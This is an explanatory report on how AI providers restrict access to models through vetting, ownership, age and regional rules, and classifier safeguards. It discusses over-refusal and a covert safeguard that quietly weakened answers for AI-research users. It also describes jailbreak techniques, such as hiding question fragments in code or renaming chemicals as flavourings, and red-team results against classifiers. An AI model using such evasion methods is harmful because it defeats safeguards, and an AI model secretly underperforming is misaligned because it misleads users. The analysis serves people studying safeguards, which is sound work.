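OpenAI expanded its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in April 2026, with identity verification among the criteria for entry, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. By May 7 there were three levels of access. Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders had the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware or finding flaws in code. A smaller group had a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also help with authorised attacks on live systems to test their defences.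 From June 1, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on stronger account security, which is sensible because anyone who steals such an account also gets its privileges.

If OpenAI removes someone from the programme, it can return them to ordinary GPT-5.5 and leave most of their work unaffected. The company can therefore act on weaker evidence than it would need to close their account.

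When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it planned to extend access beyond its Glasswing partners through two programmes, one open to applications from cybersecurity organisations and one for biologists. The biologists would get a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards. With entitlements this specific, the company could withdraw one dangerous function from one profession without affecting other users.

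Unapproved users may still reach a model through a vetted organisation. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to the earlier Mythos Preview through a third-party vendor's systems. If the report is right, a list of approved customers was not enough to prevent unauthorised access, and a provider would also need to know which suppliers can reach the model.

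### Rules on ownership and age

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic barred companies controlled from places where it does not offer its products, such as China, regardless of where those companies operate. The ban includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Previously, a Chinese company could use Claude through a subsidiary in another country. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the rule as the first of its kind from a major US AI company and reported that it could affect hundreds of millions in revenue.

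Ownership is harder to check than an address. A Chinese company might own 60% of a Singapore firm that owns 60% of a German software company. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the German one, below the 50% threshold. But it controls the Singapore firm, which controls the German company, so it can probably decide what the German company does. Anthropic's announcement refers to control as well as the threshold, which suggests that the German company would lose access. To enforce the rule, someone has to trace the chain of ownership for each business customer and check it again when shares change hands.

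Age rules affect far more people. Character.AI, a service where users talk to AI versions of fictional characters and real people, announced on October 29, 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. Other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters, were to stay available. To identify minors, the company combined its own system for estimating age with outside tools, including Persona.

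The company chose its own timetable and had almost four weeks to sort its users before the deadline. A gradual withdrawal suits a harm that builds up over months of conversation, and it gives teenagers who are attached to a character some time to adjust. It would be far too slow against a group using a model to break into hospitals. A restriction by type of user can also apply to only part of a product, as it did here, where the minors lost one function and kept their accounts.

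### Fraudulent accounts and resellers

A person whose account is banned can return through a new one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train rival models by distillation. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. Such a ban may achieve very little against the people using the accounts, even though it has no leakage when measured by account.

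The ownership rule was already in force during this period, but it did not keep Chinese companies out. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June 2026. By September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

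These figures are Anthropic's own, and the company wants tighter controls on Chinese rivals. But US agencies have made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names variants of GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets, as well as Claude. The agencies may have relied partly on what the AI companies told them, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

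Resellers also hide who sends the requests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic said that Moonshot had silently forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. In one ten-day period, almost 300,000 requests passed through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which would look normal for a single person. The Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. A usage limit might have caught the second pattern but not the first, so a provider has to look for signs that link accounts.

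Anthropic says it has built tools to detect such coordination. It has also strengthened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, the types that fraudsters had exploited most. An identity check makes each replacement account harder to obtain, but a verified customer can still pass on other people's requests, so contracts and monitoring still matter for controlling resale.

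Restricting a model to closely vetted users may reduce misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of its cases, a distillation campaign, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and The Next Web reports that all the distillation campaigns targeted generally available models rather than Mythos. This is weak evidence for vetting, because the company selected the most notable cases and the newest models were available for only part of the period. Still, a few hundred known organisations are much easier to monitor than millions of accounts that anyone can open with an email address.

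### Privacy costs and wrongful exclusion

To bar 1% of users by nationality, a provider has to check the other 99% as well, so the loss of privacy falls mainly on people the restriction isn't meant to affect. Anthropic's policy allows it to collect a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of the person's facial geometry. Persona holds the identity document and the selfie, and Anthropic can view them, for example to review an appeal. SC Media notes that users have criticised Persona's data retention. A leaked face template is harder to remedy than a leaked password because people can't change their face.

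Privacy Pointers' *The Fable 5 Shutdown* argues that access rules based on nationality could push providers to collect passports or citizenship documents, which would bring new duties to limit how they use the documents and how long they keep them. Checking everyone in advance would be excessive for models that pose little danger. It would be better to verify people when they request a capability that the provider might have to withdraw quickly. The provider would then hold records only for the users most likely to be affected by a withdrawal. This approach fails if an order covers a model that the general public already uses, as with Fable 5, because the provider must again choose between a full shutdown and a rushed check.

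Checks also exclude people by mistake. Suppose a service has 1 million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its age-estimation system catches 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The service would remove 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of those removed would be adults. If it asked only flagged users for an identity document, most of these adults could return, and the other 855,000 adults would never have to show one.

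Mistakes are harder to find when users don't know which rule they broke. In October 2026, several holders of Russian passports complained that they had lost access to Claude after verifying their identity, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). One was a paying subscriber living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers the service. Others were in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's published rules do not ban Russian citizens, and nobody has independently confirmed that the passports were the cause. The company lists other reasons it may ban an account after verification, such as the user opening it from an unsupported location or breaking the usage policy.

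The subscriber in New Zealand reported receiving no explanation for the exclusion. If nationality was the cause, the system wrongly treated a passport as evidence of where someone lives. A specific explanation would have spared the company that suspicion if the cause was something else. Users can appeal only one at a time, but a provider that records the exact reason for each exclusion can find everyone removed by a faulty rule and restore their access together.

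## Restricting access by region

A regional rule should depend on location rather than nationality, but "location" can mean at least four things: where a request comes from, where the customer lives, where the bill goes and where the servers are. Suppose a Brazilian engineer lives in Lisbon, pays with her London employer's card and uses Claude on a work trip to Shanghai, while a server in Virginia runs the model. An order to withdraw the model from China would cover her if location means where the request comes from, but not under the other three definitions.

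| Fact | Main signal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Where the request comes from | Network address | The user may connect through a computer in another country |
| Where the customer lives | Phone number, proof of address | People keep their old number after moving, and numbers are for sale |
| Where the bill goes | Payment card, billing address | An employer or relative abroad may pay, and free accounts need no card |
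| Where the servers are | Cloud region (the group of data centres handling the request) | The provider knows this exactly, but it gives no information about the user |

Anthropic tells customers with a declined card to check that their billing address matches the card's country of origin and is in a supported billing location. These requirements don't establish where the customer uses the model, so an engineer in Shanghai with a card and billing address from the same supported country would meet them.

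Server location matters for some data protection rules but is nearly useless for withdrawing access. According to Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?*, the company may by default route business customers' requests to the United States, Europe, Asia or Australia. If it switched off its servers in one country, people there could still get answers from servers in another.

### How accurate address lookups are

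To apply a geofence, the provider usually looks up a user's network address in a commercial database that assigns a location to each range of addresses. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) tested four of these databases on 37,302 observations from measurement devices and schools at known locations in 175 countries. Each database gave the wrong country in fewer than 1% of cases.

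Accuracy within a country was much worse. The median error was 3 to 16 km for fixed connections but 179 to 207 km for mobile ones, partly because mobile operators route customers across a wide area through shared equipment. In Europe, 9 to 20% of lookups were off by more than 100 km, compared with 53 to 61% in Asia and 66 to 72% in Africa. A provider could therefore apply a national block fairly precisely, but a block on one province or one US state would also block many people outside it. Buying better data may not help much. The paid version of one database reduced its median error from 19 km to 17 km and made no difference on mobile networks.

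The rare errors about countries tend to come in clusters. For example, two of the databases listed 167 satellite connections as being in the United States when they were in Fiji. A single wrong entry can cut off, or let in, many customers of one internet company. A provider that receives a burst of complaints from one network should therefore first check the database entry for that network.

Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in more than one place, since these probably belonged to shared equipment or to virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN passes a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, so websites receive that computer's address instead of the user's. The figure of under 1% therefore applies to people who aren't hiding their location.

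### Blocking a connection or closing an account

A provider can apply a regional block at the network edge. The Cloudflare servers that screen Anthropic's traffic are "Local to Customer", according to a list of suppliers archived by ConductAtlas (2026). A server there can look up the country of the user's IP address, check it against a list and refuse the request before the user logs in. The block needs no other information about the customer, and someone who leaves the region regains access immediately. But users can get around it with any VPN that the server doesn't recognise.

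The provider can also restrict the account. It collects signals over weeks or months, such as the customer's phone number, payment card and every IP address they have used, and withdraws access when enough of them point to the blocked region. This catches people who usually use a VPN but forget to turn it on once. A mistake does more harm, though, because the customer stays locked out wherever they go.

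Slack, a workplace messaging service, mistakenly deactivated some users' accounts in December 2018 while trying to comply with US sanctions. SiliconANGLE's *US sanctions prompt Slack to close accounts* (2018) reported that these users included people living in Finland, Canada and the United States who had hardly any remaining ties to Iran. Some had only visited Iran or North Korea, and one user blamed a legal trip to Cuba many years earlier. Boing Boing's *Slack reportedly bans Iranian users, even if they're not in Iran* (2018) reported that users had no time to save their data. It quoted Mahsa Alimardani, an Oxford researcher, who said the company was either incompetent at interpreting the sanctions or racist.

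Slack apologised within two days. In *An apology and an update* (2018), the company said that it held no information about nationality or ethnicity and had relied mainly on network addresses. This is compatible with the complaints, because people who live in Toronto but once logged in from Tehran are often emigrants who were visiting family. A rule based on past addresses will therefore mostly affect one ethnic group even if the software doesn't record ethnicity. Slack restored most of the accounts it had closed by mistake but did not publish their number. It also announced that it would start blocking addresses in embargoed countries without closing travellers' accounts, so that they could log in again after returning.

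Anthropic seems to use both methods. It limits Claude.ai to customers "physically located" in supported regions and warns that its apps may be missing from app stores elsewhere. From October 1, 2026, users in Russia reported that the company had blocked their accounts, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). Earlier checks had missed one user who had been paying $200 a month for more than a year.

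Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the lists of supported countries from May and November and found them identical, so the change was probably in enforcement rather than the rules. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported that a blocked user living in Georgia had published Anthropic's letter, which referred to "a large number of signals" that staff had reviewed. The letter didn't identify any of these signals, so a recent emigrant couldn't tell whether to appeal with a lease, a visa or a bank statement.

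### Travellers, roaming phones and multinational companies

A block at the edge is a temporary nuisance for most travellers, but its effect on roaming phones is less predictable. A phone abroad often sends its data through its home operator before it reaches the internet, so it appears to be at home. If a service blocked China, an Italian visitor to Beijing might keep access on an Italian SIM card and lose it on the hotel's Wi-Fi. A Chinese visitor to Rome might be blocked on a Chinese SIM card but have access on Wi-Fi. If the aim is to keep the service out of a territory, both SIM card results are wrong, and a more accurate location database wouldn't correct them.

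Multinationals cause a similar problem when they send all their offices' traffic through one country. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* reported that employees of the Chinese company Ant had used corporate accounts through a network connected to its Singapore entity. Such requests can look to the provider like ordinary traffic from Singapore.

Anthropic's rules depend on more than physical location, which makes the network address even less useful. According to Meduza, they exclude companies registered in an unsupported region and their employees, even those who work elsewhere. An employee of a German company and an employee of a Russian one could share a network address in a Berlin café but have different rights, so Anthropic would have to find out who employs them to tell them apart. The rule on controlling owners, described in the previous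 section, also requires information that an address cannot supply.

### An example with a million accounts

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 50,000 are in a region it has to block. Address lookups are 99% accurate, and 10% of the people in the region disguise their location.

The 5,000 people who disguise their location keep access, and the lookup misses 1% of the other 45,000, or 450 people. In total, 5,450 people in the target group still have the model, a leakage of 10.9%. The lookup also wrongly places 1% of the 950,000 accounts outside the region inside it, so 9,500 people lose access, a collateral loss of 1%. They make up more than one in six of the people blocked. This figure is pessimistic because it assumes that every error for an account outside the region places it inside, whereas real errors scatter across many countries.

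More accurate location lookups would mainly help people outside the region. At 99.9% accuracy, only 950 of them lose access, but 5,045 people in the region still get through, nearly all by disguising their location. To block more of these people, the provider needs another signal. Suppose it keeps the original lookups and adds a check on phone numbers and payment cards. The check catches half of the 5,450 people who got through those lookups, but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the outsiders who still had access, such as emigrants paying with a card from home. It would block 2,725 more people in the region and about 4,700 more outside it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one remaining user could do.

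### ChatGPT's four weeks away from Italy

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data while the regulator investigated a possible breach. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would defer to the Italian government and stop offering ChatGPT in Italy immediately, according to The Decoder (2023). OpenAI blocked Italian network addresses to do this, according to *ChatGPT resumes service in Italy after adding privacy disclosures and controls* (2023), a news report copied on a blog.

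On April 12, the authority published its conditions for lifting the order and gave OpenAI until April 30 to meet the main ones. These included keeping out children under 13, and older minors without their parents' consent, according to Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI also had to run a public information campaign by May 15. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned on April 28 with more information about how the company used personal data. The investigation continued. Because the block was regional, users outside Italy kept the service during the four weeks the two sides took to settle the dispute.

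Economists used the sudden block to measure how losing access affected people's work. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who shared code on GitHub. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of releasing a version of their software fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. But releases are rare, and broader measures of these programmers' activity did not change significantly. Programmers who listed no organisation showed no clear effect. *Beyond Code* (2025) found a smaller immediate fall of 8.7% in Italian users' productivity.

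Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides its users' location, rose quickly in Italy after the block. They suspect that the fall in releases came partly from the time people spent getting around the block. In a follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they note that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, so some people would have had access at home but not at the office. These findings don't show how many people evaded the block, since someone who searches for a VPN may never use one. But they do suggest that a regional block is most effective in the first few days, which is useful if the provider needs only that long to repair something.

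### Use in countries that never had the service

The best evidence on longer blocks comes from a study of scientists. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China or Russia, and early users needed a network address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether this kept scientists in such countries from using it. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart by their wording, such as ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve". They applied the classifier to nearly 80,000 preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before a journal publishes them.

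By August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% from countries with legal access. It flagged only 2–4.5% of preprints from before ChatGPT's release, at similar rates in both groups of countries, so false alarms can't explain the gap. In the first two months, when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public, detection rates did not differ significantly between countries with and without access. Over the whole period, biomedical preprints from countries without access were 7.9 percentage points more likely to show signs of ChatGPT, after adjusting for the month and type of research. For preprints in physics, computing and related fields, the gap was 2.2 points.

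Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction was ineffective in science, which is a bit stronger than their data support. Chinese researchers have more to gain from help with English than many researchers elsewhere, so they might have used ChatGPT even more without the block. To test this, they compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and again found more use in the restricted ones. But over 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so this mostly compares China with its neighbours. One person with an account can also polish a whole laboratory's papers, so a high share of papers polished with ChatGPT doesn't mean that a high share of scientists got past the block.

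Even so, the numbers suggest that the block did not keep most interested scientists out. Bao and colleagues point to a market that appeared soon after ChatGPT's launch and sold approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and suitable network addresses. OpenAI strengthened its blocks in July 2024, after the study's data end, because it was still detecting API traffic from China. Anthropic's safeguards against use from China have often failed too, according to the University of Georgia's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a summary of a WIRED article from June 2026.

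### The cost to whole populations

A regional block treats everyone in a country as a risk because of what its government or a few of its residents might do. Fortune (2026) reported that after the June 2026 suspension, a Chinese AI company complained that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". The company sells competing models and stood to gain from the suspension, but whether the complaint is valid doesn't depend on who makes it. A block on Russia, for example, cuts off a student in Moscow who has no influence over Russian policy, along with Russian intelligence officers.

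The evidence on evasion strengthens the objection. Determined people and those with an organisation behind them can pay for ways around a block, while casual users and employees who obey their company's ban on VPNs can't. The loss of access therefore falls most heavily on the people least likely to be dangerous.

Regional blocks are usually defended on the grounds that without them, there might be no service anywhere. Italy is a good example, because if OpenAI had been unable to withdraw ChatGPT from one country, it would have had to defy the regulator or switch the service off for everybody. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a weaker example than it seems, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, whom a regional block would have let through.

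The reply is convincing when a partial reduction in use is enough. A data protection authority gets much of what it wants if a company stops collecting data from 90% of the people in its country. But a hostile intelligence service needs only one working account, so a block that 10% of users can get around would do little to stop it and would still cut off millions of ordinary users. Against such a group, a provider has more reason to restrict the dangerous model or function to vetted users everywhere and leave its ordinary models available in the region.

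## Restricting single capabilities

A provider that wants a model to stop helping with cyberattacks but keep answering tax questions has no separate part of the model to delete, because training spreads each skill across billions of weights that also serve other skills. Providers therefore usually leave the weights unchanged and change the checks, tools and instructions around the model.

### Why a skill can't be cut out of a finished model

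The surest way to keep a skill out of a model is to train it on data that never teaches the skill. A model already in service would have to be retrained from scratch, which *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, describes as computationally infeasible for very large models. Machine unlearning takes less computation because it adjusts the finished model's weights to make it worse at chosen material. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts a text better. One unlearning method, gradient ascent, adjusts them in the opposite direction for texts the developer wants to remove.

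Harmless skills depend on many of the same weights as dangerous ones. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing a dangerous skill also damages harmless scientific ability because the two share vocabulary and lines of reasoning, an effect the paper calls "concept bleeding." For example, a model that can no longer plan how to grow a dangerous virus might also become worse at helping people make vaccines.

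The dangerous skill may also come back. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model can rebuild a removed skill, such as a chemical synthesis, by combining harmless facts it still has. They also cite several studies in which researchers restored unlearned knowledge by training a model on a few examples. Users of a hosted model usually can't retrain it, but the provider might restore the skill by accident. According to *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), further training can bring removed knowledge back even when the new data is unrelated to the dangerous subject. The provider would therefore have to test for the skill again after every update.

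Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose separating sensitive skills before training starts. In each layer of the network, they put a large core that handles general knowledge and a small module for each sensitive subject. A text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time, so much of what is specific to virology ends up in the module. When the model runs, each layer adds up the outputs of the parts that are switched on:

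layer output = core + a × virology + b × cybersecurity + …

Each letter is 1 or 0, and setting *a* to 0 removes the virology module. In tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, switching off a module made the model perform much like one trained without that subject's data.

Even leaving a category out of the training data doesn't remove all of a model's ability in it. In a test with children's stories, a model trained without deadline stories did as well on them as an ordinary model does 65% of the way through its training, presumably because other stories teach much of the same English. A separate model with its module for deadline stories switched off did as well as an ordinary model does 61% of the way through.

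A provider could switch off such a module in minutes, but only if it had chosen the module's subject before training. Removing a cybersecurity module would also take away skills that defenders use to repair their own systems.

### Controls around the model, from fastest to slowest

The times below are rough estimates for a provider that has already built the controls. Only the time for a new classifier is based on published cases, which come from Fable 5.

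| Measure | What the provider changes | Likely time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a tool, such as web access or code execution | One setting | Minutes | Harmless users lose the tool too |
| Reroute flagged requests to a fallback model | A routing rule | Minutes to hours | The fallback may be able to do the same harm |
| Block known patterns | A list of phrases, files or web addresses | Minutes to hours | Attackers can reword |
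| Lower a classifier's threshold | One number, then a check on recent traffic | Hours | More false alarms |
| Change the model's instructions | A text sent with each conversation | Hours to days, with testing | The model may not follow them |
| Train a new classifier | Examples, training and tests | Days to weeks | It may miss new kinds of attack |
| Unlearn or retrain | The weights | Weeks to months | Side effects on other skills |

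Users can't easily get around a disabled tool because the model doesn't operate tools directly. To open a web page or run a program, it writes a request that ordinary software carries out. If the software stops carrying out those requests, prompting the model can't restore the tool. But disabling tools doesn't stop the model from writing harmful text, such as advice on growing a pathogen.

On February 22, 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, though it could still answer questions and generate other images. Gemini had been producing historically false pictures, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, and Google had acknowledged the problem the day before. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for cases where a range was plainly wrong.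 Google began restoring the function in late August, about six months later, starting with paying users in English.

Chinese companies restricted photo recognition in their AI apps during the national university entrance exam in June 2025, for which more than 13 million students had registered. Bloomberg reported that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended the function during exam hours to stop candidates from photographing questions to get answers. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photos but refused to answer questions about pictures of test papers. This narrower restriction leaves other uses available, such as translating a menu, but the system must be able to recognise a test paper. Neither measure by itself stops someone from typing out a question, though that takes longer.

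A provider can also withhold a function from new customers only. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company stopped new API accounts from editing the model's earlier turns in a conversation while keeping its record of reasoning. Distillers had used such edits to extract the reasoning. Existing accounts kept the function for the time being. This avoids breaking customers' programs, but any distiller who already has an account can still use the method.

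Blocking known patterns means comparing each request with a list, such as the wording of published jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Exact matching rarely affects harmless users, but it is easy to evade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and told the model to reassemble them. Others had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. A list of banned phrases would probably miss both. However, disguising a request can make the model's answers less accurate. In tests of two disguises, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other.

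Providers usually change a model's instructions through a new system prompt, which is text that comes before the user's first message. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model tended to give dosage advice for illegal drugs when users said they would take them anyway. The company therefore rewrote its app's system prompt before launch to rule out most such advice.

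The card also compares Fable 5 with and without the app's prompt on a broad set of test questions. With the prompt, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell from 3.1% to 1.5%, while the share of harmless requests that were refused rose from 0.01% to 0.49%. This looks like a good tradeoff, but the prompt affects only people who use the app, because API customers generally write their own instructions.

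### What a classifier's threshold decides

A classifier scores each request by how likely it is to be harmful, and the provider blocks requests that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the provider can choose between two thresholds.

| | Catches 99%, 1% false alarms | Catches 99.9%, 5% false alarms |
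|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 990 | 999 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 100,000 | About 500,000 |

Harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones that even at the milder setting, 99 of every 100 blocked requests are harmless. The stricter setting stops 9 more harmful requests and blocks about 400,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 44,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. This tradeoff would be absurd if the harmful requests were for clumsy scam emails, but it might be reasonable if each could help someone build a biological weapon.

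The table understates the value of the stricter setting against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, that falls to about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each block, but repeated blocks also give the provider a reason to look at the account.

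A better classifier can reduce false alarms without letting more attacks through. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, while a newer system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, the earlier classifiers would refuse 38,000 of 10 million ordinary requests, and the newer system would flag 5,000.

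The newer system first screens all traffic with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while answering. It passes suspicious conversations to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier that examines the answer in the context of the question. Because a flag at the first stage only triggers the second, the provider can make the first stage oversensitive without refusing more users.

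A provider also can't run a check on every request if the check costs nearly as much as the answer. In an earlier two-stage version, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. Screening 10 million requests would then cost about as much as running the second classifier 4.3 million times (10 million ÷ 3, plus 1 million).

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking these systems. Nobody found a single method that got the newest one to give fully detailed answers to all eight test questions about these weapons. Experts working outside the bounty programme had found such a method against the earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cybersecurity requests are probably harder to police than weapons requests, because programmers routinely ask about bugs and crashes, while few people have an innocent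 reason to ask about nerve agents.

### Fable 5's wide safety margin

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It set them to block any request that did not look clearly safe, expecting this to block many harmless ones. Anthropic calls these blocked but probably harmless requests a safety margin, and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

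In a later account of the cybersecurity rules, Anthropic distinguishes four kinds of use. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They are also meant to block "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, because only context separates this from a crime. Much "low-risk dual use", such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, falls within the safety margin. Debugging and secure coding count as benign, and any block on them is probably a mistake.

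When a classifier in one of these areas blocked a request, Anthropic's apps sent the request to Opus 4.8 and told the user which model had answered. This limits the damage from false alarms, since the user gets a slightly worse answer instead of none. It also restricts less than a refusal would, because users lose only the difference between the two models. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, Fable 5 with its safeguards performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8. The approach works only if the fallback model is safe enough for the blocked task.

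At launch, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. In a test that openly asked the model to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. But they did so after an average of 27 steps, so an attacker might have obtained useful work before the block.

Disguised attacks were harder to stop. An automated attacker that could rewind and retry completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8. The UK government's AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but not reliably a complete one.

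The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a switch. Switching the conversation back to Fable 5 may trigger the classifier again, because the original request is still in the conversation. If users turn automatic switching off, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead.

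### The classifier trained after the June report

By June 30, 18 days after the suspension began, Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the method in Amazon's report. The classifier also causes more false alarms in coding. Anthropic describes the reported bypass as a minor jailbreak, which reaches into the safety margin or slightly beyond it but doesn't unlock the dangerous behaviour the classifiers protect against. A universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

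The new classifier may have done little to reduce the danger. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, but Anthropic's tests had found that it could identify the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's separate safeguards stop the request, the user may get much the same help. The change still helped answer the government's specific complaint, and it might catch related methods that do more harm, but Anthropic published no figure for those.

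Outside reports suggest that the false alarms were a nuisance. rentierdigital, a personal blog, reports that the benchmark project BridgeMind reran its coding tests the day after Fable 5 returned. Only 3 of 12 debugging tasks reached Fable 5, and the rest went to Opus 4.8. The sample is tiny and the report is second-hand, but the result fits what the company had said to expect. it-daily's *False Positives* reported that developers working close to a computer's hardware had particular trouble, and that common programming terms such as "unsafe" or "hook" in their files could trigger a block.

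A classifier is more likely to wrongly flag a long task than a short question because each step is another chance for error. If each step had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a 40-step task would have a 33% chance of at least one. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks. Task length may partly explain these refusals, but the test also includes many science questions, which Fable 5's classifiers tended to flag.

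Anthropic narrowed the restrictions over the following months. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules that define which content to block, consulted experts, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related switches from Fable 5 to an Opus model fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results or symptoms now mostly reach Fable 5, while those on virology or drug design still go to Opus.

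With Fable 5.1 in September, the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's coding tool intervened about 60% less often per session. Part of that drop came from a policy change, as Anthropic now allows the model to find software flaws but not to build exploits for them. Both the 60% and the 85% figures measure the improvement for ordinary users, not whether more harmful requests get through.

The set of requests that should be blocked also changes as other models improve. Anthropic said it aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. By that standard, a request that should be blocked in June may be harmless by December because a rival has released a better model. A provider that never updates its classifiers will therefore keep blocking things that anyone can get elsewhere.

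### The restriction users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, aimed at people building advanced AI models. It triggered a day of angry complaints, some of which described it wrongly. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests for help with such work to a lesser model and that the documentation didn't disclose this. The original system card contradicts both points. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the software developer Willison (2026), quotes the card's statements that the safeguard would not be visible to users and that Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model".

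Instead, Fable 5 itself would give weaker answers. The card listed three ways to do this: altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or applying a small set of extra weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The disclosure was in a 319-page document that few customers would read, so the complaint about secrecy was fair, though its details were often wrong.

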